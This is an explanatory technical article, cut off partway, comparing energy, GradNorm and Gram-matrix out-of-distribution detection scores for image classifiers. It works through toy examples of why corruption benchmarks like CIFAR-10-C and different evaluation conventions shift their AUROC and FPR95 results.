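# Energy, GradNorm and Gram-matrix scores for out-of-distribution detection: why their performance varies across corruption benchmarks and backbones

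## What is an out-of-distribution score, and how do corrupted images test it?

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising inputs that differ from a machine-learning model's training data. The usual setting is image classification. A classifier trained on photographs of ten kinds of object will assign one of those ten labels to any image, even a chest X-ray or random static. A detector also gives each image a number, called an out-of-distribution score, which should separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones. If the score falls on the unfamiliar side of a threshold, the system can withhold the label and pass the image to a person.

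Researchers call images similar to the training data in-distribution (ID) and other images out-of-distribution (OOD). Much of the disagreement in the field is about what counts as similar, and corrupted images, such as blurred or noisy copies of ordinary photographs, make this disagreement apparent.

*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples with In-distribution Examples and Gram Matrices* (Sastry and Oore, 2019) proposed the Gram-matrix detector. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) proposed the energy score, and *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild* (Huang, Geng and Li, 2021) proposed GradNorm. All three scores are post-hoc, meaning they work on an already trained classifier without changing its weights, but they take their signal from different places inside it.

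### From photograph to prediction

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, such as airplane, bird, dog and truck. A classifier trained on it receives a photograph of a dog as a grid of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each. Convolutional layers, which make up most of a network such as a ResNet, slide small learned filters across the grid. Each filter produces a map, called a channel, of where its pattern occurs and how strongly. The numbers in the map are called activations. Early layers respond mostly to edges and textures, and later layers respond to larger arrangements that have more to do with the class.

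The Gram-matrix detector uses activations from many layers of the network. For each pair of channels in a layer, it measures how strongly the two activation patterns occur together and compares the result with the range produced by training images of the predicted class. If the classifier predicts "dog" but the intermediate activations look nothing like those for training images of dogs, Sastry and Oore treat the mismatch as a sign that the image is OOD.

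After the last convolutional layer, a typical ResNet averages each channel down to one number. These numbers, 512 in a ResNet-18, form the penultimate feature vector. A final linear layer turns this vector into ten logits, one per class, each a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. The energy score is a single number computed from only these logits, and it is high when at least one logit is high.

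Softmax then converts the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. For example, with three classes instead of ten, logits of 5 for dog, 2 for cat and 1 for horse become probabilities of 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%. Adding 10 to all three logits would not change these probabilities. Softmax therefore discards the overall level of the logits, which the energy score keeps.

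GradNorm measures how steeply the gap between the prediction and an even split over all classes changes with the final layer's weights. The score depends on both the penultimate features and the softmax probabilities, and computing it requires no true label.

Published comparisons of these scores usually include a few others. The standard baseline is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the probability of the predicted class, which is 93.6% for the dog above. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed it in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. The Mahalanobis score, from *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018), measures the distance from an image's features to the nearest class average, scaled by how widely the training features spread in each direction. Nearest-neighbour distance,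 from *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022), rescales the penultimate feature vector to length one and measures its distance to the k-th closest training example.

### Thresholds, AUROC and FPR95

A detector needs a threshold to turn a score into a decision. Liu and colleagues use only ID data to choose a threshold that accepts a high fraction of ID images, and Huang and colleagues give 95% as a common choice. The Gram-matrix detector instead gives high values to unfamiliar images, so Sastry and Oore set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the deviations and flag anything above it. Setting these thresholds requires no OOD images, which is useful because nobody knows in advance which unfamiliar images will turn up. Because the thresholds depend on ID data, they change whenever someone changes the definition of ID.

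Some invented scores show how researchers grade a detector. Higher means more familiar.

| Group | Scores |
|---|---|
| Five ID photographs | 9.1, 8.4, 7.7, 6.9, 4.2 |
| Five OOD images, batch A | 6.5, 5.8, 5.0, 3.6, 2.5 |
| Five OOD images, batch B | 9.6, 9.3, 8.8, 8.0, 5.1 |

The most common measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which needs no threshold. Hendrycks and Gimpel interpret it as the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. Here, that is the probability that a random ID photograph scores higher than a random OOD image. Pairing each of the five ID photographs with each of the five OOD images in Batch A gives 25 pairs. The top four photographs score higher than all five OOD images, and the one at 4.2 scores higher than two of them, so the AUROC is 22 out of 25, or 88%, compared with 50% for random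 guessing.

FPR95 is the share of OOD images that the detector wrongly accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of ID images. With only five ID photographs, the threshold must accept all of them, so it sits at the lowest ID score, 4.2. The detector then accepts three images from batch A, which gives an FPR95 of 60%. If the lowest-scoring photograph had scored 6.0 instead, AUROC would have risen from 88% to 96%, while FPR95 would have fallen from 60% to 20%. FPR95 depends on the lowest ID scores, so a few odd-looking ID images can make it much worse.

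The score orders only 7 of batch B's 25 pairs correctly, an AUROC of 28%, and all five images pass the threshold. An AUROC this far below 50% means that the score still carries information but with the wrong sign, since the unfamiliar images usually receive scores that mark them as more familiar than the familiar ones. Reversing the score would raise batch B's AUROC to 72% but lower batch A's from 88% to 12%, so it wouldn't help a user who doesn't know which batch is coming.

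Such figures are hard to compare across papers because conventions differ. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) treats ID as the positive class and uses high scores to indicate ID. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark covering nearly 40 detection methods, treats OOD as the positive class and uses high scores to indicate OOD. Switching both the positive class and the direction of the score leaves AUROC unchanged, as Hendrycks and Gimpel point out, but switching only one turns 88% into 12%. A very low AUROC may therefore come from mismatched conventions rather than a failure of the score.

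The value of FPR95 depends on how it is defined. With OOD as the positive class, it is literally the share of familiar images that the detector flags while catching 95% of the unfamiliar ones. For batch A that figure is 20%, since a threshold just above 6.5 catches every OOD image and wrongly flags only the photograph at 4.2. Sastry and Oore instead report the share of OOD images caught when 95% of ID images pass, which is 40% here, and a higher figure is better. The same ten scores can therefore yield 60%, 20% or 40%.

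### What a corruption changes

An image can differ from the training data through semantic shift, where it shows a class that the training labels do not include, or through covariate shift, where its appearance changes but its class does not. Yang and colleagues describe covariate shift as a change in P(x), the distribution of images, while P(y|x), the probability of each label given the image, stays fixed. For the CIFAR-10 classifier, a teapot is a semantic shift and a dog in fog is a covariate shift.

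New classes and covariate shift are hard to separate in practice. Photographs of new classes often come from a different source than the training set, with different subjects and framing, so they may bring a covariate shift too. Yang and colleagues also point to cases where the distinction depends on how one describes the task. For example, if the training classes are dogs and vehicles, a cat is a new class, but it is an unusual-looking member of a known class if the same classifier has learned to tell animals from vehicles.

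Benchmarks for semantic shift divide new classes into near-OOD, which resemble the training classes, and far-OOD, which plainly differ from them. For CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues put other everyday objects in the near group and digits, textures and scenery in the far group. For ImageNet, whose 1,000 classes are so varied that resemblance is difficult to judge, they sort the datasets by how hard each one is to detect.

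Corruption benchmarks are meant to isolate covariate shift. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which applies 15 algorithms that imitate ordinary image damage to the ImageNet validation images. These corruptions fall into four groups (noise, blur, weather and digital distortions), and each has five severities, giving 75 altered versions of every image. CIFAR-10-C does the same for CIFAR-10. The paper also provides one extra corruption per group, which is why some studies count 19 types.

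Each corruption changes the dog photograph differently. Defocus blur smears each point over its surroundings, as a badly focused lens does, which removes the fine detail of the fur and the sharp edges but keeps the silhouette. Gaussian noise imitates a camera in poor light by adding a random value to every pixel, so a smooth wall behind the dog looks finely grained. Fog adds a pale, uneven haze over the whole image and lowers the contrast, and the algorithm generates a new haze pattern for each image.

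The severity levels rank images within one corruption type but are not comparable across types. Hendrycks and Dietterich note that fog often hides an object's class more than a change of brightness does, and they divide classification errors by those of a reference network, AlexNet, before averaging them. AUROC has no such correction, so an average over 15 types mixes easy and hard ones. The files are also lightly compressed JPEGs, so an image with Gaussian noise has slight compression damage too. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on these corruptions, since the purpose is to test how a network performs on kinds of damage it was not trained on.

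The benchmark was designed to test whether classifiers stay accurate on corrupted images. It does not specify what a detector should do with a corrupted image, and later papers have given at least four incompatible answers.

### Four verdicts on one blurred dog

Suppose that defocus blur lowers the dog photograph's score from 7.7 to 3.0. Whether that is good news depends on the experiment.

| Use of corrupted images | What the score should separate | Right answer for the blurred dog |
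|---|---|---|
| Target to detect | Clean images from corrupted ones | Flag it |
| ID images to accept (full-spectrum detection) | Known classes, clean or corrupted, from new classes | Accept it |
| Disturbance on both sides | Corrupted known classes from corrupted new classes | Accept it, and flag a blurred teapot |
| Possible errors (failure detection) | Correct predictions from wrong ones | Accept it if the classifier's answer is "dog", otherwise flag it |

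If the detector is meant to flag corrupted images, a score of 3.0 is a complete success, because all five clean photographs in the toy list score higher. The argument for flagging them is that a changed appearance can make a classifier unreliable even when the class is familiar. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Anthony, Liang and colleagues, 2026) counts photographs of skin lesions as OOD if they contain ink marks or colour charts. These degrade the classifier's performance, and the medical metadata does not identify them, so detection has to rely on the image itself. *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* (2024) also treats covariate shift as something to detect in its own right.

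A detector should not necessarily flag every slightly blurred image. *Bridging In- and Out-of-distribution Samples for Their Better Discriminability* (2021) starts from the idea that severe corruption turns an in-distribution (ID) image into an out-of-distribution (OOD) one, and argues that some corrupted images should count as ID and others as OOD. In *TASTE*, Kozyra and Reinert (2026) test on perturbed versions of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but they design their score to respond to the part of a shift that affects the classifier's output. A large visible change can therefore leave the score almost unchanged if the classifier is insensitive to it.

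**Corrupted images as ID.** If corrupted images count as ID, the blurred dog's score of 3.0 is a failure, because it is higher than only one of the five scores in batch A. Adding the dog to the ID group lowers the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images from 4.2 to 3.0, and FPR95 rises from 60% to 80%, although no score has changed. Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022) introduced this setting in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They argued that machine learning aims to generalise beyond the training distribution, and that rejecting known classes for their appearance contradicts this aim. One of their benchmarks adds CIFAR-10-C to the ordinary CIFAR-10 test images and requires the detector to accept both. Zhang and colleagues adopt the same rule and give the example of a blurry dog, which should still count as a dog.

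Fog on a road covers familiar cars and unfamiliar vehicles alike. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) therefore applies the 15 corruptions, all at severity 5, to both the ID and the OOD datasets, and calls the results covariate-shifted ID and covariate-shifted OOD. A typical test pairs CIFAR-100-C with a corrupted version of SVHN, a dataset of house numbers.

In this design, the dog's score of 3.0 cannot be judged alone. If blur lowers a teapot's score from 5.0 to 1.5, the dog still ranks higher, so AUROC does not fall for that pair. But a threshold of 4.2, set earlier on clean photographs, would reject both images. A good AUROC under shared corruption is therefore little evidence that a deployed threshold still works.

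Yang, Zhou and Liu's benchmark partly overlaps with this design because it includes CIFAR-100-C among its far-OOD sets. *ICONIC-444* (2026), which presents a dataset of 3.1 million images for OOD research, uses corruption as a disturbance and tracks detection performance as severity rises from level zero (clean images).

A fourth use treats corruption as a source of classifier errors. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) object to the question behind the other three uses. They argue that whether a blurred dog is an "outlier" is subjective, and that most people who want a detector want to catch the classifier's mistakes. They therefore count an image as one to reject if the classifier's prediction is wrong. Their tests include all 15 corruptions at all five severities on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. *TrustLoRA* (2025) applies the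 same principle to a mixed stream, where the system should accept only correct predictions and reject both new classes and misclassified images of known classes. Ordinary OOD detection, by contrast, counts it as correct to accept a blurred dog even if the classifier has labelled it "frog". *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024) describes a similar criterion from Averly and Chao, called model-specific OOD.

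If a detector is meant to reject the images its classifier gets wrong, then which images it should reject depends on the backbone, the trained network that supplies the features. One ResNet may recognise a blurred dog while another labels it a cat, so the same photograph should be accepted with the first network and rejected with the second. Jaeger and colleagues point out that a method that alters the classifier may lower its accuracy and still get a *better* AUROC, because the added mistakes are easy to detect. They recommend using the area under the risk-coverage curve instead, which averages the error rate among accepted images over all possible thresholds. Lower values are better, and additional classifier errors are less likely to improve the result.

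## How does the energy score work, and how can a corruption shift it?

The energy score is a smoothed version of the largest logit. To compute it, one exponentiates every logit, adds up the results and takes the logarithm:

energy score = log [exp(f₁) + exp(f₂) + … + exp(f_K)]

Here fₖ is the logit of class k, and K is the number of classes. Large logits dominate a sum of exponentials, so the score lies between the largest logit and the largest logit plus log K, where log K is 2.3 for ten classes and 6.9 for a thousand. The energy score and the largest logit often rank images almost identically. *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Ye and colleagues, 2024) reports an average AUROC on CIFAR-10 of 89.90% for the largest logit and 90.00% for the energy score.

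### From the Gibbs distribution to a score

The name comes from statistical physics. The Gibbs distribution gives each state of a system a probability proportional to exp(−E/T), where E is the state's energy and T is the temperature, so low-energy states are the likely ones. Liu and colleagues treat an image x paired with a label k as a state and set its energy to minus the logit, E(x, k) = −fₖ(x). For a given image, the probability of each label is then

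p(k | x) = exp(fₖ/T) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ/T)

At T = 1 this is ordinary softmax. The sum in the denominator is called the partition function, and its logarithm multiplied by −T is the Helmholtz free energy of the image:

E(x) = −T log Σⱼ exp(fⱼ/T)

Low energy means familiar, so the detector thresholds −E(x). With T = 1, that is the energy score.

The temperature T controls how much the smaller logits count. As T approaches zero, −E(x) approaches the largest logit. At very high T, it approaches the average logit plus T log K. Since T log K is the same for every image, images are then ranked by their average logit, regardless of which class stands out. Liu and colleagues found that FPR95 got worse as they raised T from 1 to 1,000 on a CIFAR-10 classifier. They recommend T = 1, so T needs no tuning.

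### What softmax confidence hides

Dividing the largest exponentiated logit by the sum gives the MSP, so the two scores are linked exactly:

log MSP = largest logit − energy score

ID images tend to have both a high top logit and a high energy score. Liu and colleagues argue that the subtraction cancels much of what separates them from OOD images. In their example, a classifier gives a CIFAR-10 photograph and an SVHN house number softmax confidences of 1.0 and 0.99, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11. By the identity above, the top logits must have been about 11.2 and 7.1, so nearly all of the gap in energy comes from the top logit. These two images were chosen as an illustration, so they are weak evidence. Over all of SVHN, switching from MSP to energy improved FPR95 from 48.49% to 35.59% but slightly lowered AUROC, from 91.89% to 90.96%.

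Some invented logits for three classes (dog, cat and horse) show how the scores respond to a corruption.

| Image | Logits | Average logit | MSP | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean dog | 10, 2, 1 | 4.33 | 0.9995 | 10.00 |
| Corruption lowers the top logit | 6, 2, 1 | 3.00 | 0.976 | 6.02 |
| Corruption raises the top logit | 12, 2, 1 | 5.00 | 0.9999 | 12.00 |
| Second row with 6 added to every logit | 12, 8, 7 | 9.00 | 0.976 | 12.02 |

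In the second row, the energy score drops by four while MSP barely changes. A threshold of 8 on the energy score would flag the image. In the third row, the corrupted dog image has a higher energy score than the clean one, so it appears more in-distribution. If the task is to flag corrupted images and most of them shift this way, AUROC falls below 50%.

The energy score can rise even if the top logit doesn't. If two images have the same top logit, the one whose class is less certain gets the higher energy score, because its other logits add more to the sum. Logits of 6, 6 and 6 score 7.10, while logits of 6, 2 and 1 score 6.02, even though the first set makes all three classes equally probable. A corruption that raises the competing logits and leaves the top one unchanged therefore makes an image look more in-distribution by its energy score and less so by MSP.

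### What training leaves open

The fourth row has the same softmax probabilities as the second, but its energy score is six higher. Adding a constant c to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged but raises the energy score by c, because it multiplies every exponential in the score's sum by exp(c).

Classifiers normally train on the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true class. This equals the energy score minus the true class's logit. Adding a constant c to every logit raises both terms by c, so the loss stays the same. Training could in principle add a different constant to each image's logits without penalty. *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (2019) calls this an "extra degree of freedom" in the logits and uses it to define a density over images. Similarly, Elflein (2021) argues in *Out-of-distribution Detection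 with Energy-based Models* that cross-entropy training alone gives no meaning to the size of the sum of exponentiated logits, which some models use as a measure of certainty.

How much freedom is left in practice? The energy score can be split exactly into two parts:

energy score = average logit + average over classes of −log p(k | x)

The softmax output completely determines the second part, which is 3.02 in both the second and fourth rows. Only the average logit has no effect on the loss.

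With the usual last layer, the average logit should vary less than the general argument suggests. For each training image, the gradient pushes the true class's logit up by one minus its probability and every other logit down by its probability. These pushes add up to zero, so plain gradient descent never changes the sum of the class weight vectors. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each step, drives that sum towards zero. The average logit is the dot product of the feature vector and the average weight vector, plus a constant, so it should end up nearly the same for every image, clean or corrupted. The ResNet-18 that Wu and colleagues start from was trained this way, with stochastic gradient descent and weight decay. Optimisers such as Adam, which rescale each weight's step separately, break the exact cancellation.

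This is a derivation, but it is easy to check by recording the average logit. If it holds, the jump from the second row to the fourth is unlikely in such a network. The third row is still possible, because the loss doesn't constrain how far apart the logits are on images unlike the training data.

*TriScore* (2026) addresses a different kind of offset. Some classes tend to have higher logits than others on ID data, regardless of the evidence in a particular image, and this adds a class-level bias to the raw energy. *TriScore* subtracts each class's average ID logit before computing the score. Because this correction is the same for every image, it doesn't remove a constant that a corruption adds to all the logits of one image.

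### Energy as a density

The original case for the energy score goes further than a comparison of logits. In the conference version of their paper, Liu and colleagues define a probability density over images:

p(x) = exp(−E(x)/T) / Z, so log p(x) = −E(x)/T − log Z

Z is the integral of exp(−E(x)/T) over all possible images. Nobody can compute it, but it is the same for every image, so it does not affect their ranking. On this reading, an energy threshold rejects the images with the lowest density, while MSP distorts the density by mixing in the top logit. A 2021 revision of the paper drops this equation and bases its argument on training instead. Minimizing the loss lowers the energy of the true label and raises the energies of the other labels. The true label dominates the free energy of a training image, so training should lower the free energy too.

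The training argument holds for images the model already classifies well, because a small gradient step taken directly on the logits raises the energy score whenever the true class has more than half of the probability. But this doesn't imply that the score stays low on images outside the training set.

The density equation is weaker support for the energy score. Any set of logits defines a density over images as long as Z is finite, but training with cross-entropy doesn't push that density to match the density of the data. Adding 3 to all the logits of one image multiplies its density relative to other images by about 20 without changing the loss.

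Elflein showed that the two densities can differ greatly by training a small network to classify points from three well-separated clusters in a plane. Accuracy quickly reached 100%, but the density implied by the logits increased with distance from the training points. If it keeps increasing, Z is infinite and the formula does not define a density. For images, Z is finite because pixel values are bounded, but the mismatch with the data density remains.

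Results for JEM, the model in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, are also evidence against density as the explanation for the energy score's success. JEM is trained explicitly to fit the density of the images as well as their labels, so its density should be an excellent detector if density is what makes energy useful. But with CIFAR-10 as ID and SVHN as OOD, Liu and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.67 for JEM's likelihood and 0.89 for its softmax confidence, against 0.91 for the energy of an ordinary classifier. A conference reviewer of their paper asked why energy did so much better than JEM's density score when the two formulas differ only by a constant, and was later satisfied with their reply.

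Even an accurate density might be a poor detector. Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022) prove in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* that ranking images by their true density is equivalent to ranking them with an ideal classifier that separates ID images from uniform random noise. That task requires little knowledge of how natural photographs differ from one another. In their tests, the likelihood from PixelCNN++, a generative model trained on CIFAR-10, had an AUROC of 7.14% against SVHN. Interpreting energy as a density therefore seems to add little. For an ordinary classifier, it is safer to treat energy as a soft maximum of the logits and examine what changes them.

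### Feature length, direction and image damage

Each logit is a product of the feature vector h with the class's weight vector wₖ, plus a constant bₖ:

fₖ = ‖wₖ‖ × ‖h‖ × cos θₖ + bₖ

The double bars mean Euclidean length rather than the L1 norm, and θₖ is the angle between the two vectors. The weights are fixed after training, so a corruption can change the weight length in the top logit only by changing which class has the largest logit. Otherwise, it can change the top logit only by changing the feature vector's length or direction.

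Suppose the dog class has weight length 1 and no added constant, and the clean photograph has feature length 12.5 and cosine 0.8, so its logit is 10. Shortening the feature vector to 7.5 lowers the logit to 6, and so does turning it until the cosine is 0.48. But if the length grows to 18.75 while the cosine falls to 0.64, the logit rises to 12, so the corrupted image scores higher than the clean one even though its feature vector is less aligned with the dog class's weight vector.

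What follows for particular corruptions is derived from the arithmetic of the layers, not measured.

**Blur** weakens the activations of filters that respond to edges and fine texture. If this weakening carries through to the last layer, the feature vector gets shorter and the energy score falls. The vector can also change direction. For example, a frog without its texture may produce features more like those of a class with large smooth areas, such as airplanes.

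**Noise** can have the opposite effect early in the network. Most convolutional networks use ReLU, which sets negative activations to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. An edge filter outputs zero over a smooth wall, but pixel noise makes that output fluctuate around zero with standard deviation σ. ReLU keeps only the positive half, so the average activation rises from zero to about 0.4σ. Later layers may amplify or suppress this extra activity, so this calculation alone doesn't show whether the final feature vector gets longer or shorter.

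**Lost contrast** is the simplest case. In a ReLU network with no added constants, halving every input halves every logit. If the inputs are measured from mid-grey, halving them halves the contrast, and the clean dog's logits become 5, 1 and 0.5. The energy score falls from 10.00 to 5.03 and MSP only to 0.971, because the feature vector gets shorter but keeps its direction. Real networks contain added constants, so as contrast disappears the logits approach those for a plain grey image, which could be high or low.

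Elflein uses a result by Hein and colleagues that a ReLU network eventually behaves like a single linear function plus a constant as its input is multiplied by larger and larger numbers. Each logit then changes at a steady rate, and if any of them increases, the energy score grows without limit. Elflein proves that a modified last layer, with non-negative features and only negative weights, can prevent this growth.

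An experiment in the same thesis shows how much scale can matter. Elflein fine-tuned a classifier of clothing images to have high energy on random noise, then tested it on Japanese characters. With pixel values from 0 to 1, it separated the characters from the clothing perfectly, with an area under the precision-recall curve of 100%. When the characters kept their raw pixel values of 0 to 255, the area fell to 30.69%. For two test sets of equal size, a completely reversed ranking gives this same value (1 − ln 2), so the classifier rated essentially every character as more familiar than every item of clothing. The content of the images was the same in both tests, although a 255-fold change in scale is far beyond any photographic corruption.

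To find out which mechanism matters on CIFAR-10-C, one would record the feature length and the cosine for the same photographs at each severity, because a fall in AUROC alone doesn't show which mechanism caused it.

### Fine-tuning with outliers

Ordinary training constrains energy only loosely, so Liu and colleagues also propose fine-tuning a trained classifier to control it directly. They fine-tune for ten epochs on the labelled ID data and a large collection of unlabelled outliers, for which they used 80 Million Tiny Images with the CIFAR images removed. The loss is cross-entropy plus 0.1 times an energy penalty. For CIFAR-10, the penalty applies to ID images with energy above −23 and to outliers with energy below −5, and it grows with the square of the distance past the threshold.

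The clean dog, with an energy of about −10, would incur a penalty of 13² = 169 before the weighting. The network can reduce this penalty by adding 13 to all of its logits, which doesn't change its prediction. Fine-tuning reduced average FPR95 on CIFAR-10 from 33.01% to 3.32%, while classification error stayed at about 5%. Because fine-tuning changes the weights, the resulting detector is no longer post-hoc.

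Bitterwolf and colleagues worked out what this procedure would produce with unlimited data and a perfectly flexible network. Their proof also relies on the additive constant. First choose logits that give the best class probabilities, then add whatever constant gives the best energy. The two goals don't conflict, so the network can meet both. Let q be the probability that an image comes from the ID set and not from the outliers. The best energy is the average of the two margins weighted by q and 1 − q, which for CIFAR-10 gives

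energy score = 5 + 18q

An image that could only be ID scores 23, one that could only be an outlier scores 5, and one equally likely to be either scores 14. Because the score always increases with q, it ranks images exactly as an ideal binary classifier would when separating ID images from training outliers.

The equivalence makes the choice of outliers crucial. When Bitterwolf and colleagues used OpenImages as the outliers, the fine-tuned energy score reached an AUROC of 99.52% on held-out OpenImages photographs but only 76.90% on CIFAR-100, where a plain classifier's MSP reached 89.61%. With 80 Million Tiny Images, the source of both CIFAR datasets, the CIFAR-100 figure was 93.81%. They also warn that if the ID images and the outliers were resized by different methods, the detector can learn that difference and fail to generalise. Blur and compression alter the same kind of low-level detail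 as resizing does, so they could plausibly shift such a detector's score even when the class stays the same.

Wu and colleagues object to the usual density-based justification for fine-tuning. Z is constant only while the classifier's weights are fixed, so lowering an image's energy during fine-tuning does not necessarily raise its density. They estimated Z from benchmark images during fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 and found that it fluctuated widely. Their alternative loss uses the difference in energy between an altered image and an ID image, so Z cancels. Average AUROC rose from 96.22% to 96.30% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.32% to 88.03% on CIFAR-100.

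Wu and colleagues use altered training images, including blurred and noisy ones, as outliers, and their loss pushes these towards higher energy than the originals. They train for this energy gap because, as they acknowledge, an ordinary trained classifier may not have it. A detector tuned this way should flag the blurred dog image, even in applications where accepting it would be correct.

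## What does GradNorm measure?

GradNorm is named after the norm, or size, of a gradient. In training, a loss measures the gap between a classifier's prediction and a target, and the gradient lists how quickly that loss would change if each weight changed slightly. A detector can compute the gradient for a test image without updating any weights, then reduce it to one number. A test image has no label, so the designer of the score has to choose the target. Two early papers on gradient scores use different targets and give opposite predictions about which images have large gradients.

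### Large gradients for which images?

Lee and AlRegib (2020), in *Gradients as a Measure of Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, expected unfamiliar images to produce larger gradients than familiar ones. During training, a prediction far from its label causes a large update. They reasoned that a trained network already has useful features for a familiar image, so fitting a new label would only require linking those features to the label. An unfamiliar image would also need new features, and so a larger update.

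Their target marks every class as correct at once. The loss is binary cross-entropy, which treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. They record the squared Euclidean norm of the gradient for every set of weights and constants in a ResNet-18. When they trained the network on MNIST's handwritten digits, the gradients were generally smaller for new MNIST digits than for house numbers or CIFAR-10 photographs.

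Huang and colleagues expected familiar images to produce larger gradients than unfamiliar ones. Their target is the uniform distribution, which gives each of C classes a probability of 1/C. A classifier is usually confident about a familiar image, so its prediction is far from uniform and the gradient is large. Its prediction for an unfamiliar image should be closer to uniform, so the gradient should be smaller.

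Whether ID or OOD images have larger gradients depends on the target used in the loss. Huang and colleagues also tried the predicted class as the target, and ID images then had the smaller gradients. That makes sense, because training minimises this loss on ID images. But the ID and OOD scores overlapped heavily. Even with the sign reversed so that ID images scored higher, FPR95 on SUN, a set of scene photographs, was 48.35 points worse than with the uniform target.

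The choice of layers matters too. Lee and AlRegib's argument is about learning new features, which happens before the last layer, whereas the argument for the uniform target needs only the last layer. They also pass the list of gradient norms to a small second network rather than thresholding a norm directly. They train this network on both ID and OOD images, so it can use a difference in either direction at any layer.

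With such a detector, the choice of target makes little difference in easy cases. *Probing the Purview of Neural Networks via Gradient Analysis* (Lee, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) compared nine targets that need no true label, including ones that mark only the top few classes or only the animals. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, every target gave an AUROC between 99.82% and 99.90%. The paper also found that the gap in gradient size between ID and OOD images was widest for a network trained on MNIST and narrower for networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

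### Deriving the score

Huang and colleagues' loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the uniform distribution and the prediction:

KL = −(1/C) Σ_c log p_c − log C

Here p_c is the softmax probability of class c. The divergence is zero when all classes are equally probable and grows as the probabilities become less equal. At temperature T = 1, the average of −log p_c equals the energy score minus the average logit, so the divergence equals that difference minus a constant. If the average logit barely varies between images, as it should after ordinary training, the divergence ranks images almost exactly as the energy score does, so anything GradNorm adds to the energy score must come from taking the gradient.

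The first step is to see how the loss depends on the logits. Since log p_c = f_c/T − log Σⱼ exp(fⱼ/T), raising the logit f_c has two effects: it raises the first term for class c only, and it raises the logarithm for every class at a rate of p_c/T. Averaging over the classes gives

∂KL/∂f_c = (1/T) (p_c − 1/C)

This is positive for classes with more than an even share of the probability and negative for the rest.

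The next step goes from logits to weights. Since f_c = Σᵢ w_ic hᵢ + b_c, where hᵢ is a penultimate feature, changing the weight w_ic changes f_c at a rate of hᵢ. By the chain rule,

∂KL/∂w_ic = (1/T) hᵢ (p_c − 1/C)

Each entry of the last-layer gradient is a feature multiplied by the gap between a class's predicted probability and the uniform probability. In a ResNet-18 with ten classes, 512 features and ten probabilities therefore determine all 5,120 entries.

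GradNorm is the L1 norm of this gradient, the sum of the absolute values of its entries. Because each entry is a product, the sum splits into two factors:

GradNorm = (1/T) × Σᵢ |hᵢ| × Σ_c |1/C − p_c|

The first sum is the feature norm, and the second can be called the output factor. Both can be computed from the forward pass, so GradNorm requires no backpropagation. As Igoe, Chung and colleagues (2022) point out in *How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?*, the output factor is twice the total variation distance between the prediction and the uniform distribution. That distance is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions give to the same set of classes.

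Adding the same constant to every logit changes neither factor, so GradNorm is unaffected by an offset that can shift the energy score without changing the prediction. GradNorm is sensitive to the overall strength of the image's features through the feature norm.

### A corrupted dog with a higher score

Suppose a ten-class classifier gives a clean photograph of a dog a probability of 0.99 for the dog class and spreads the remaining 0.01 evenly over the other nine. The dog probability is 0.89 above the uniform value of 0.1, and the other nine probabilities fall below it by a total of 0.89, so the output factor is 0.89 + 0.89 = 1.78. With an assumed feature norm of 40 and T = 1, the score is 40 × 1.78 = 71.2.

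| Image | Feature norm | Top probability | Output factor | GradNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean dog | 40 | 0.99 | 1.78 | 71.2 |
| Corrupted dog, same norm | 40 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 40.0 |
| Noisy dog, larger norm | 75 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 75.0 |

In the second row, the classifier is less certain and the score falls, as intended. In the third row, noise has also raised the feature norm to 75, so the image scores higher than the clean one. Any norm above 71.2 would have reversed the ranking.

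A much smaller increase in the feature norm is enough when the classifier stays confident, because the output factor then varies little and differences in score come mainly from the norm. The output factor can't exceed 2(1 − 1/C), which is 1.8 for ten classes. It is 1.78 at a top probability of 0.99 and 1.70 at 0.95, so a corrupted image with a top probability of 0.95 scores higher than the clean one once its norm passes 41.9, an increase of about 5%.

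The factor also depends on where the remaining probability goes. If the classifier gives 0.60 to dog and 0.40 to cat, the output factor is 1.6, compared with 1.0 when the other 0.40 is spread evenly. With 1,000 classes, even a prediction split evenly between ten classes has an output factor of 1.98, compared with 1.998 for a prediction that is certain of one class. Going from the certain prediction to the split one would reduce MSP from 1 to 0.1, but it would reduce GradNorm by less than 1% if the feature norm stayed the same.

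The same algebra explains the poor result when the target is the predicted class. The score becomes the feature norm times 2(1 − p), where p is the top probability. With the same feature norm, the clean dog scores 0.8 and the corrupted dog scores 32, so a low score now indicates a familiar image. If familiar images also tend to have larger feature norms, the norm raises their scores while the factor 2(1 − p) lowers them, whereas with the uniform target both factors raise them.

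### What moves the feature norm?

We can expect familiar images to have large feature norms because, once the network classifies a training image correctly, lengthening its feature vector usually widens the gap between the logits and lowers the loss.

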